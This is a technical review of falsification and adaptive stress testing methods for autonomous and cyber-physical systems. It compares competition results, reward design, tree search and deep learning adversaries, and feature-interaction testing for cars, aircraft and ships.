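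Eight tools took part in the 2026 falsification competition. Because most of the methods involve chance, each team ran its tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. Random sampling had the same budget. The teams used their own computers, so Khandait and colleagues compare simulation counts rather than running times.

The table shows selected results for the fixed input format, in which signals change in steps. Each cell shows the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in those successful runs. NNβ is a requirement on the magnet controller. It is harder to violate than the standard version because its tolerance is looser. CC2 and CC5 concern the chasing cars. FalCAuN has no results in this format.

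| Method | AT1 | AT51 | AT6b | NNβ | CC2 | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 10 (20.5) | 10 (472.2) | 4 (357.8) | 10 (12.4) | 10 (37.4) |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (13.5) | 4 (981.8) | 1 (305) | 10 (10.8) | 10 (33.4) |
| ATheNA | 0 | 10 (85.9) | 9 (293.6) | – | 10 (83.5) | 10 (91.9) |
| CRLFal | 10 (30.7) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (53.3) | – | 10 (4.2) | 10 (4.5) |
| FlexiFal | – | 10 (77.5) | 10 (265) | – | – | 10 (450) |
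| ForeSee | 8 (472.6) | 10 (34) | 10 (252.4) | 5 (808.8) | 0 | 10 (52.2) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | 10 (36.4) | 9 (316.7) | 10 (170.1) | 10 (1.1) | 7 (250.9) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (10.1) | 6 (782.2) | 0 | 10 (14.8) | 10 (32.2) |

The organisers declared no winner, and the results in the table support that decision. GLLMPro needed only one simulation to falsify AT1, where random sampling failed in all ten runs, but on CC5 it succeeded less often than random sampling and took longer. ForeSee never falsified CC2, which random sampling falsified in about 12 simulations. No tool falsified SC, the requirement on a steam condenser.

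CRLFal has the most impressive record on the 16 transmission and chasing-car requirements. It falsified 15 of them in every run and the other in eight out of ten runs, even though its team stopped each run after 100 simulations. It has no results for the fuel controller, the magnet or the pacemaker, so the competition doesn't show how well it works on other kinds of system.

Differences in set-up make the figures harder to compare. Ψ-TaLiRo used a form of Bayesian optimisation that shares its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, so its count for AT1 includes work on nine other requirements. Its results also date from 2025. FlexiFal's team chose some settings by trial and error, and ATheNA's scores came from studying the models in advance. The simulation counts don't include that work.

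The means can also mislead because they leave out failed runs. On CCx, which requires all five chasing cars to keep their distance, ATheNA succeeded in three runs with a mean of 46.7 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in six with a mean of 396.7. However, ATheNA's seven failed runs used up to 1,500 simulations each. If every failed run used the full budget, ATheNA used about 3,500 simulations per success and random sampling about 1,400.

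### Language models and the one-simulation successes

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, in the format that lets each team choose how to shape the input signals. They used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and stopped each run after 100 simulations to save money. They ranked the tools by the number of successful runs, then by the mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six of them (AT1, AT2, NNx, CC1, CC2 and F16), it found a counterexample with its first simulation in every run.

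It never succeeded on AT51, AT54, NNβ or SC. FReaK, the best 2025 tool on 20 of the 21 requirements, falsified all four in every run, taking between 2.4 and 45.1 simulations on average. The failures may be partly due to the model and the input format. GLLMPro, with a larger model, a budget of 1,500 and the fixed format, falsified AT51, AT54 and NNβ in every run. The format certainly matters for AT51, which random sampling falsified in one of ten runs when the signals were smooth and in all ten when they changed in steps.

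Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the one-simulation successes to the model's use of meaningful names. To test this, they gave a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, only numbered inputs and scores, and then added the signal names and the formula. The mean numbers of simulations were:

| Requirement | Numbers and scores only | With names and formula |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 25.2 (one run failed) | 1.4 |
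| AT2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| CC1 | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| CC2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| NNx | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F16 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The extra information clearly helped with AT1 and CC1. It made no difference to NNx and did not help with F16, the aircraft ground collision benchmark. Because the names and the formula were provided together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

ATheNA's competition entry includes a hint for each requirement, describing inputs that should push the system towards failure. For all six requirements, the hint is to push the inputs to the ends of their ranges: full throttle and no brake for AT1, AT2 and CC1, no throttle and full brake for CC2, the highest target position for NNx, and the largest roll with the lowest pitch for F16. The hint for AT51, the first-gear requirement, is the throttle sequence given earlier, and the hint for AT54 is an arc. LLM-Falsifier succeeded immediately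 where an extreme input was likely to work, but failed on AT51 and AT54, which need inputs with a particular shape.

The paper's description of first-simulation success as essentially impossible for a purely numerical optimiser is too strong. In its own results, FReaK matches LLM-Falsifier's mean of one simulation on F16, and in the 2026 competition ForeSee falsified a fuel-control requirement with its first simulation in every run. A very simple procedure would also have found the AT1 failure. Holding the throttle and brake each at one end of its range for the whole run gives four combinations, and one of them, full throttle without braking, is the known counterexample. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) describes a tool that generates extreme values more often for this reason.

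Familiarity with the benchmarks could also have helped. The transmission model has been public for more than a decade, and *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives ATheNA's hints in plain English. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the models were trained on such text. Memory is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because a model that had learned the published hints should have done better on AT51. For AT1, ordinary knowledge of cars is enough. An open-source model that found the same counterexample produced a short explanation that exceeding the speed limit requires high throttle and low brake.

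A convincing test of whether familiarity with the benchmark explains the results would use a private simulator, or the public one with misleading signal names and reversed scales. If the model still needed only one or two simulations on a private system with accurate names, familiarity could not be the reason. The published results for LLM-Falsifier and GLLMPro don't include such a test.

### What random sampling shows about the benchmarks

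Random sampling falsified 12 of the same 21 requirements in all ten runs. In the fixed format, it did so for 15 of the 24 requirements on the transmission, fuel controller, magnet, chasing cars, condenser and pacemaker. On these requirements, the competition mainly measures how quickly a tool finds a failure that random sampling would find anyway.

The simulation counts also give a rough idea of how common the failures are. If random sampling needs about n simulations on average to find a failure, roughly one input in n causes one. For AT2 with smooth signals the mean is 7.6, so about 13% of inputs violate the requirement. For AT6b it is 251, or about 0.4% of inputs. Early testing would normally catch a failure as common as the one in AT2, so finding it is weak evidence that a tool can find the rare failures that remain in a mature design.

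Difficult benchmarks such as AT1 are more informative. Random sampling found no counterexample to AT1 in 15,000 simulations over ten runs. The car only just exceeds the limit at full throttle, so an input has to stay close to full throttle, with almost no braking, for the whole 20 seconds. In the fixed format, an input has four throttle values and four brake values. If every throttle value had to be in the top tenth of its range and every brake value in the bottom tenth, one random input in 100 million would qualify. Among inputs that use only minimum and maximum values, one in 256 would.

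The chasing cars show a similar contrast. Random sampling easily produces a gap of more than 40 between the last two cars, which violates CC1. But it never falsified CC4, which requires the same two cars to regularly regain a gap of at least 8 and hold it for five seconds. CRLFal and ForeSee each falsified CC4 in eight of ten runs. Since the search controls only the first car, a CC4 violation is much closer to the interaction failures that engineers worry about, and guided search has a clear advantage in finding it.

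The competition organisers recognise the shortage of good benchmarks, and in 2025 they added five synthetic models that a program generated to serve as benchmarks. More benchmarks like CC4, where random sampling fails and a real mechanism links several components, would better test how useful the tools are in practice.

Older studies support guided search. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) found in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that following robustness led to failures more consistently than uniform sampling. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) compares random sampling with a search that uses a neural network to generate promising inputs. Each method had 50 runs of 300 simulations. One version of the neural search began with the same 75 random inputs as the random baseline, so any later difference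 came from the search. This version was never worse than random sampling and was usually much better.

This is a good design for an engineering team to copy. A random baseline is easy to run in parallel, and its simulations can also be used to train a surrogate model. It also reveals problems with the search. If random sampling finds failures that the optimiser misses, as with ForeSee on CC2, the score may be guiding the search away from failures or the optimiser may be badly set up. Without the baseline, a team might take the optimiser's empty result as evidence that the system is safe.

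### Choosing a method

A sensible campaign starts with a few runs that hold every signal at one end of its range, then a few hundred random runs if the simulator is fast enough. If these find a failure, engineers can fix it before spending time on a more complicated search. If they don't, the choice of search method depends largely on how long each simulation takes. Running 1,500 simulations takes 25 minutes at one second each, 25 hours at one minute each and about two months at one hour each.

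For simulations that take seconds, CMA-ES or simulated annealing with restarts is a good default. CMA-ES can also run a whole batch of simulations in parallel. For simulations that take minutes, Bayesian optimisation or a language model can be worth the extra computation. When each simulation takes an hour or more, a surrogate model may be the only practical choice, and engineers should check early how well it predicts runs it was not trained on.

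Whether LLM-Falsifier saves time over random sampling depends on how long each simulation takes. With gpt-5-mini, each step took about 82 seconds on the transmission benchmark. For AT6b, the tool needed 4.7 simulations on average, compared with 251.3 for random sampling. If gpt-5-mini accounted for nearly all of the 82 seconds, LLM-Falsifier is faster when a simulation takes more than about 1.6 seconds. For AT2, which random sampling falsifies in 7.6 simulations, the threshold is about 12 seconds. Running the random tests in parallel would raise both thresholds.

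The number of inputs narrows the choice further. Bayesian optimisation is attractive for the aircraft benchmark, which has three starting angles, but much less attractive for the chasing cars, which need 40 numbers. CMA-ES can handle 40, and reinforcement learning avoids choosing them all at once. Automata learning works only if a few levels per signal are enough to cause the failure.

The form of the requirement matters as much. For a single limit on one signal, robustness is usually a good guide and most methods work. When a requirement combines different units, it is better to use ForeSee or to try to falsify each half separately. If the robustness score stays flat, as it does for gears, random sampling is hard to beat, and a surrogate that predicts the system's outputs, like FReaK's, has more information to use than one that predicts only the score. When a violation depends on a long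 chain of reactions between vehicles, reinforcement learning looks like the best first choice, though the current evidence comes mainly from simulations of one line of five cars.

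## Searching for the most likely failure with adaptive stress testing

A search that controls other road users can nearly always produce a crash that a good controller would be no better at avoiding than a bad one, as when the oncoming car swerves late. Minimising robustness can make this worse, because a harsher disturbance often pushes the score further below zero. Hand-written rules can discard some of these runs afterwards, as in the two-lane highway study. Adaptive stress testing (AST) changes the search itself by penalising every unlikely disturbance and looking for the failure with the lowest total penalty.

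### Turning the problem into a reward

Lee and colleagues express the search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In AST, the agent is an adversary that acts on the whole simulator, including the system under test, and its actions are the disturbances.

If a run has T disturbances, x₀ to x_{T−1}, and passes through the states s₀ to s_T, the problem is to

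maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}) subject to s_T ∈ E,

where E is the set of failure states. The disturbance model p may depend on the state, but the formula treats the disturbances at different steps as otherwise independent.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards and has no direct way to impose the constraint, so the reward has to do that work:

| Situation | Reward |
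|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a constant of zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
| Any other step | log p(x_t given s_t) |

The miss distance measures how close the run came to failing. For two aircraft, it can be their separation at the closest point. If no miss distance can be defined, a large negative constant can be used instead, but then a near miss gets the same penalty as a run in which nothing happened. R_E is the same for every failure, however severe, so once the search has found a failure, it can improve its total only by making the run more likely.

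The logarithms turn the product into a sum, because log(ab) = log a + log b. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the path with the largest sum also has the largest product. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the logarithm's convexity, but the logarithm is concave. The rewards must also count equally at every step. Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, and a factor of 0.99 per step would reduce the penalty for a disturbance at the last of 50 steps to 61% of the penalty for the same disturbance at the first.

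For the constraint to hold, a failing run must always beat a run that doesn't fail:

R_E + L_fail > −d + L_safe,

where L_fail and L_safe are the summed logs of the two runs. If R_E is too small, the search settles for an ordinary near miss, because failing costs more than it earns.

### A radar that misreads the gap

In a constructed example, a car follows another for ten time steps, and at each step its radar misreads the gap by a random amount. The errors are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation (sigma) 1. The car loses its safe gap if the radar overestimates the gap by at least 4 sigma at one critical step, or by at least 1.5 sigma at each of five particular steps. The log density of an error x is

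log p(x) = −x²/2 − 0.92.

A single error of 4 sigma therefore lowers the log-likelihood by 16/2 = 8. Five errors of 1.5 sigma lower it by 5 × 2.25/2 = 5.6. The constant lowers it by another 9.19 in every ten-step run, whatever the errors. Errors not mentioned in the table are zero.

| Run | Summed log density | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, misses failure by 3 metres | −9.19 | −12.19 | −12.19 |
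| One error of 4 sigma, fails | −17.19 | −17.19 | 82.81 |
| Five errors of 1.5 sigma, fails | −14.81 | −14.81 | 85.19 |

With R_E = 100, the run with five modest errors has the highest total reward. Its density is about 11 times (e^2.375) that of the run with one large error. With R_E = 0, the run without any failure has the highest total reward, but measuring the miss in feet instead of metres would turn 3 into 9.8 and change that result. A small event reward therefore brings back the scale problem that affects robustness, and a large one removes it.

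In theory, the best path is the same for any sufficiently large gap in reward between failing and not failing. In practice, the size of the gap can affect what a learning algorithm finds. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the fixed penalty for runs without a collision while testing a truck's planning software, using 300 training runs for each setting. The share of runs that ended in a collision was 45% with a penalty of 500 and 96% with a penalty of 10,000. The average log density fell from −2,465 to −5,360, so the larger penalty produced more failures but less likely ones. The collision rate did not rise steadily with the penalty (1,000 gave 72% and 5,000 gave 55%), so it is worth trying several values.

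### Steering a simulator through its random seed

An agent can't observe the state if the simulator doesn't expose it. The aviation authority supplied its ACAS X prototypes as compiled programs that did not expose their internal state, and many large simulators consist of parts whose state is also hidden.

Lee and colleagues get around this by controlling only the random seeds, the integers that start a pseudorandom number generator. The simulator uses each seed to draw a disturbance from p(x | s), and the same seed in the same state always produces the same disturbance. The search therefore only needs the simulator to reset to the starting state, advance one step with a given seed, and report whether the run has ended. Each step returns the density of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. To get back to an earlier state, the search resets the simulator and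 replays the seeds that led there.

The list of seeds used so far can then stand in for the hidden state. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of these lists, starting from an empty one. Each iteration is one complete simulation:

1. Starting at the root, the search decides at each node whether to try a new seed or reuse an old one. It draws a new seed if the node has fewer than k · N^α seeds, where N is the number of visits to the node.
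2. Otherwise it picks an old seed by nearly the same rule that ForeSee uses to choose a path through a formula, favouring seeds with a high average total reward from that point on and seeds it has rarely tried.
3. When it reaches a list of seeds that isn't in the tree, it adds a node for it. From there it draws seeds at random until the run ends.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for each seed it chose inside the tree.
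5. If the run's total is the highest so far, it saves the full list of seeds.

The first step, progressive widening, is necessary because the number of possible seeds is practically unlimited. Without it, the search would try a new seed on every visit and never identify the promising ones. With the values used for ACAS X, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits. Step 5 matters because the best run often comes from the random part of a simulation, which the tree doesn't record.

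The output is a list of seeds that reproduces the failure exactly. Most simulators need only one change, a way to set the global seed. Drawing seeds at random automatically draws disturbances from the disturbance model. In the two-aircraft tests, the search ran 2,000 iterations of up to 50 steps for each starting position. Given the same computing time, it found near-collisions where plain random simulation found none.

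One drawback of seeds is that the search can't slightly adjust a promising disturbance, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. It can only try more seeds until one produces a better disturbance. In the radar example, about one seed in 15 gives an overestimate of at least 1.5 sigma, and about one in 32,000 gives at least 4 sigma. Tree search could find the five modest errors one at a time, if each brought the car closer to failure, but it would rarely find the large one.

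### Neural networks at a pedestrian crossing

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network that chooses the disturbances directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in an early experiment with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. For each pedestrian, the search chose six numbers per step: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The network took the simulator's state as input and output the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the program drew the disturbances. After each batch of runs, trust region policy optimisation adjusted the network while limiting how much its behaviour could change at once.

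The car was deliberately made unsafe: it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. In one scenario, a pedestrian started 2 metres from the middle of the near lane. In another, the pedestrian started 4 metres away, and in the third, two pedestrians crossed from opposite sides. Rewards closer to zero mean more likely collisions.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
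|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues report that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search. That is right for the first and third scenarios, but in the second it needed 43% as many. The tree-search figures are averages from single runs, multiplied by 100 to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. Without the multiplication, tree search took about 18,500 steps to find a collision in the second scenario, far fewer than deep learning. It still took 6 times as many steps as deep learning in the first scenario and 16 times as many in the third.

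Deep learning found more likely collisions than tree search in all three because a network can learn to set the sensor errors close to zero. A likely collision at this crossing needs hardly any sensor error, and a random seed almost never makes every error small at the same time. When Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree-search rewards without sensor errors, the first improved from −131 to −71, which removed most of the gap.

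The search still found collisions that were the pedestrian's fault, even though it penalised unlikely behaviour. In the first and third scenarios, the pedestrian walked towards the car, and these collisions gave engineers nothing to fix. Only the second scenario exposed the car's real weakness. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame.

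The network in this experiment needed access to the simulator's state, and each new starting position needed a new network. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) removed both limits with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. It receives only its own previous action and the starting conditions, and trains on randomly chosen starts. They divided five starting variables into two ranges each, giving 32 regions, and ran the older methods from the centre of each region. Tree search found collisions in 21 regions, and the original type of network found them in 29. From the same centres, the single recurrent network found collisions in 25 regions, but these collisions were more likely on average than those found by either older method. When it could also try other starting points within each region,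 it found collisions in all 32. One network covering a range of starts is more practical than hundreds of separate searches, though the evidence here comes only from one simple crossing and a car designed to be easy to hit.

Both pedestrian experiments based their reward on the Mahalanobis distance M instead of the log density. For a single Gaussian error, M is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Koren and Kochenderfer penalized each step by M, and the earlier study used log(1 + M). The log density of a Gaussian falls with M²/2, so these penalties can change which failure ranks as most likely. In the radar example, a penalty of M totals 4 for the single large error and 7.5 for the five modest errors. With log(1 + M), the totals are 1.6 and 4.6. The single large error has the smaller total under both penalties, even though its probability density is lower. A team that wants the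 most likely failure under a Gaussian model should use a penalty of M²/2.

### Failures that a baseline avoids

Engineers often want to know whether a new version of a system fails where the old one didn't. Differential AST, which Lee and colleagues developed for this purpose, runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with the system under test and the other with a baseline, and gives both the same seeds. The disturbances are identical until the systems' behavior diverges, after which each simulator draws disturbances that suit its own situation. Engineers could instead run AST on the new version alone and replay each failure on the old one, but then the old version's behavior would not influence the search.

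With miss distances d₁ for the system under test and d₂ for the baseline, and an event reward of 100, the rewards at the end of the two runs add up as follows:

| Outcome | Reward at the end |
|---|---|
| Only the system under test fails | 100 + d₂ |
| Both fail | 0 |
| Neither fails | d₂ − d₁ |
| Only the baseline fails | −100 − d₁ |

Comparing the system under test with a baseline discourages many unavoidable failures without requiring a definition of blame, because a last-second swerve that makes both systems fail gets no reward. For the same reason, the method can't detect a weakness that the two systems share. The event reward also has to be larger than any likely difference between the two systems' miss distances. Otherwise the search can score well by moving the baseline far from danger without making the system under test fail.

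At every step before the end, the reward includes the log densities from both simulators. The result is therefore the most likely pair of runs, which may not contain the most likely failure of the new system that the old one avoids. The tree search needs no changes, because two simulators driven by one seed behave like a single larger simulator.

### What "most likely" means

AST finds likely failures "according to a prescribed probability model", as *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) puts it, and the choice of model can decide the result. Suppose the radar errors follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which makes large errors more common, as they often are in real sensors. An error of x sigma now lowers the log density by √2 · |x|, which comes to 5.7 for the single large error and 10.6 for the five modest ones together. The single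 error's density is now about 140 times that of the five modest ones, so AST returns the single error instead. An engineer who had measured only the standard deviation of the errors couldn't tell which answer was right, because it is the same in both models.

Density is also different from probability. To get a probability, one has to add up the density over all the runs that fail in a given way, and a dense run may have few failing neighbours. With the original Gaussian errors, the two kinds of failure compare like this:

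| Kind of failure | Density of its densest run (relative) | Probability per run |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 sigma at one step | 1 | 32 in a million |
| At least 1.5 sigma at five steps | 11 | 1.3 in a million |

Failure from a single large error is 24 times as probable as failure from five, even though its most likely run has only an eleventh of the probability density. It requires only one extreme error, and the other nine can take any value, while the other kind of failure requires five large errors at once. AST returns the run with five large errors, but that kind of failure accounts for only 4% of the total, so fixing it first would leave the failure rate almost unchanged.

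One argument for adaptive stress testing is that the most likely failure provides a bound, because every other failure is at most as likely (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*). The bound applies to the density of each individual run, not to how often the system fails overall or in a particular way. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) therefore measures the two separately, with one score for the highest density among the failures found and others for the estimated failure probability. In some systems, failures are widely scattered with no prominent type, as *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports for one driving scenario.

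Units can also matter when runs differ in length. If the radar error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a step with no error has a density of about 4 per metre, and its log is +1.4. In centimetres the density is 0.04 and the log is −3.2. Each extra step with no error therefore raises the total in metres, which would favour late failures, and lowers it in centimetres, which would favour early ones. Subtracting the log density of a zero error at every step removes this dependence on units.

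Lee and colleagues call their path densities an unnormalised measure of likelihood. The density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for one near-collision in their aircraft tests is therefore not a rate of about 1 in 4,000, and they describe the manoeuvre as very rare in operation. Each search begins from a fixed start, so the density leaves out how likely the aircraft were to be in their starting positions. Lee and colleagues also judge sudden aggressive manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts that the simulator doesn't include.

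### Trucks, language models and ships

AST is now used well beyond aircraft. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists uses in driving, electric ferries and planning by language models. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2025), an example of the last, uses tree search to vary the prompt wording and sensor data given to a language model in a driving simulation, looking for combinations that make the model highly uncertain or cause a crash. Few engineers could say how probable a particular wording is, so the disturbance model for prompts depends heavily on judgement.

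The truck study gives the clearest recent evidence of what AST can and can't find. Warner and colleagues tested a commercial planner in a simulated highway manoeuvre in which another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and they added errors to the perceived position of that vehicle. They compared AST with ordinary random simulation and with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to reproduce the whole range of failures (*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, 2024).

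| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST, after training | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion sampling, after training | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

AST produced collisions efficiently, at about 2 cents of computing each, compared with 52 cents for diffusion sampling, but it did not find the most likely ones. Its collisions were on average almost 1,400 log units less likely than those from diffusion sampling, whereas the two failures in the radar example differ by 2.4. Part of the gap could come from runs of different lengths. Another part clearly comes from wasted disturbance. Warner and colleagues found that the trained adversary first pushed the vehicle's perceived position to the right, which did nothing to cause the crash, before pushing it to the left. AST aims to find the most likely failure, but it returns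 only the best run that one search found.

The disturbance model in this study was based on a sensor requirement rather than measurements. The error in the forward direction had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Warner and colleagues argue that any sensor that meets this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is reasonable for the size of each error, but the model draws a new, independent error at every step. A misaligned sensor could stay within the limit and still be wrong in the same direction for several seconds. The model assigns such a run of errors a very low probability, although it may be what causes a collision.

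*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies AST to ships. Co-simulation connects separately built models, such as those of an engine and an autopilot, without revealing their code. The test targeted one ship's collision avoidance software while the adversary steered two other ships. Earlier maritime versions of AST changed a ship's motion at short fixed intervals, which could produce jerky and unrealistic pursuits. Here the adversary could steer only by setting waypoints, at most five per ship. Each waypoint could turn the course by at most 30 degrees, and the adversary could choose a new one only when the ship came within 300 metres of the last.

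Sitorus and colleagues trained each learning algorithm five times on 100 traffic situations, and most training runs took more than five days. Proximal policy optimisation with a recurrent network caused collisions in 66.8% of the situations on average, compared with 65.2% for the same algorithm without memory and 51.8% for soft actor-critic. The advantage over soft actor-critic is convincing, but the scores without memory ranged from 58% to 71%, which makes the 1.6-point gain from memory unconvincing. The study compares the learning algorithms only with each other, so it doesn't show how many collisions randomly chosen waypoints would have caused.

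The study's stated goal is to find the most likely failure, but its reward contains no model of real traffic. One part of the reward favours small changes of course, using a bell curve whose shape was chosen by hand, and another favours steering to intercept the ship under test. The collisions may look plausible, but the method does not rank them by how often they would happen at sea. They also result from a weakness known in advance, that the avoidance software responds to only one ship at a time.

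When Sitorus and colleagues changed the software under test to avoid other ships by turning to port instead of starboard, the trained adversary's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. After more training on a mixture of both versions, the adversary reached 55% against either. Without that retraining, an engineer could easily have concluded that turning to port was much safer, but the rate had fallen because the adversary had never been trained against that version.

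## Testing several functions or several vehicles together

In the ship tests, the search targeted one ship's software and used the other ships only to create difficult situations for it. A search like that mostly finds weaknesses in the target. To find interaction failures, engineers can reward the search for making parts of the system conflict, or fill the simulator with other agents that have their own destinations and try to avoid accidents. Either way, they need to check that a failure depends on the combination, such as by repeating the run with one part alone to see whether the failure disappears.

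*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) points out that tests of single components scale well but miss interactions among components, which tests of the whole system can capture. An early study of functions inside one car showed that whether whole-system tests capture these interactions depends heavily on the search's objective.

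### Functions that share the brakes

Several driving functions in a car can command the same brakes and throttle. Suppose cruise control commands the car to speed up to keep pace with the car ahead just as a pedestrian steps into the road, and pedestrian protection commands it to brake. Both functions are working correctly, but separate software, called the integration component, selects which command the car follows, and its rules may be wrong.

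*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) presents FITEST, a search method for finding such failures. The team tested two versions of a self-driving system from the company IEE. Both had cruise control, emergency braking, pedestrian protection and traffic sign recognition, but they used different rules for settling conflicts between these functions. The simulated scene contained a leading car, a pedestrian and a traffic sign. The search chose nine values, including the starting speeds, the pedestrian's direction and the thickness of the fog.

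FITEST sets a separate target for every pairing of a branch in the integration component with a safety requirement. With five requirements, a component with 20 branches would have 100 targets. Each run gets a score from 0 to 3 for each target, and the search tries to lower it:

| Score | What happened in the run |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | The integration component never used this branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It used the branch but did not unsafely override the function responsible for the requirement |
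| Above 0, up to 1 | It unsafely overrode that function, but the requirement still held |
| 0 | It unsafely overrode that function, and the car violated the requirement |

In an unsafe override, the car brakes less, or accelerates more, than the responsible function commanded. Within each band, the score depends on a distance x, rescaled as x/(x + 1), so a pedestrian 3 metres away contributes 0.75 and one 1 metre away contributes 0.5. This keeps every rescaled distance between 0 and 1, which avoids the scale problem of ordinary robustness.

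As printed, the formula also gives an override distance of zero when the two commands are equal, so a function whose command passes through unchanged counts as overridden. Adding a small constant for ties would fix this. The flaw doesn't inflate the published failure counts, because Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used a separate check for those. They counted a run as a failure only if the whole system violated a requirement and the responsible function, running alone under the same conditions, did not.

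They compared FITEST's objective with two simpler ones, using the same search algorithm for all three. Each objective had 20 runs of 12 hours on each version of the system. The table shows the mean number of interaction failures per run:

| Objective | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Use every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Use every branch and violate every requirement | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| The same, with an unsafe override | 5.9 | 7.2 |

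Since only the objective changed, this is good evidence that targeting the conflict itself helps. Full branch coverage of the integration component does not ensure that a run will find interaction failures, since even the runs that found none executed every branch.

IEE's engineers had already written rules for the conflicts they knew about. They looked at four randomly chosen failures and confirmed that all four were new to them and came from interactions. The sample is small, but because it was random, it is much more convincing than a hand-picked one.

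The check for interactions is not fully reliable. When pedestrian protection runs alone, the car doesn't speed up to follow the leading car, so it may reach the crossing point before or after the pedestrian. The collision can then disappear because of timing, even if the integration component's choice was sound. The definition of an unsafe override also counts harder braking as always safer, and the simulation had no car behind the test car, so a rear-end collision caused by braking too hard would go undetected.

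*Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, describes ARIEL, a tool that changes the integration rules until the failing tests pass. Some faults are wrong thresholds, such as activating pedestrian protection only when the car is already too close. Others come from the order of the rules. Suppose the speed limit is 80 km/h, the car is doing 85 and the car ahead is doing 90. If the software first checks a rule that activates cruise control whenever the car ahead is faster, it never reaches the rule that enforces the limit. ARIEL repaired the two systems in five and eleven hours on average, while the alternative repair methods succeeded in at most 12 of 20 runs.

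FITEST and ARIEL both need access to the integration rules. An end-to-end driving system, where trained models handle most of the processing between camera and steering, may have no such rules. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) test such a system by comparing two versions of it. Because one update can affect hundreds of connected components, their search looks for scenes in which an update has changed the car's safety-related behaviour. The search can show that something has gone wrong between components, but not which ones are responsible.

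### A street full of copies

No integration component settles conflicts between vehicles. Each car predicts what the others will do and adjusts its plan, which changes what the others should predict.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a self-driving car avoids a collision with a scripted vehicle. When a copy of the car replaces the scripted vehicle, with the same starting point and destination, the two collide. In contract terms, the car may guarantee to avoid any vehicle that keeps to its course, which a copy of the car doesn't do.

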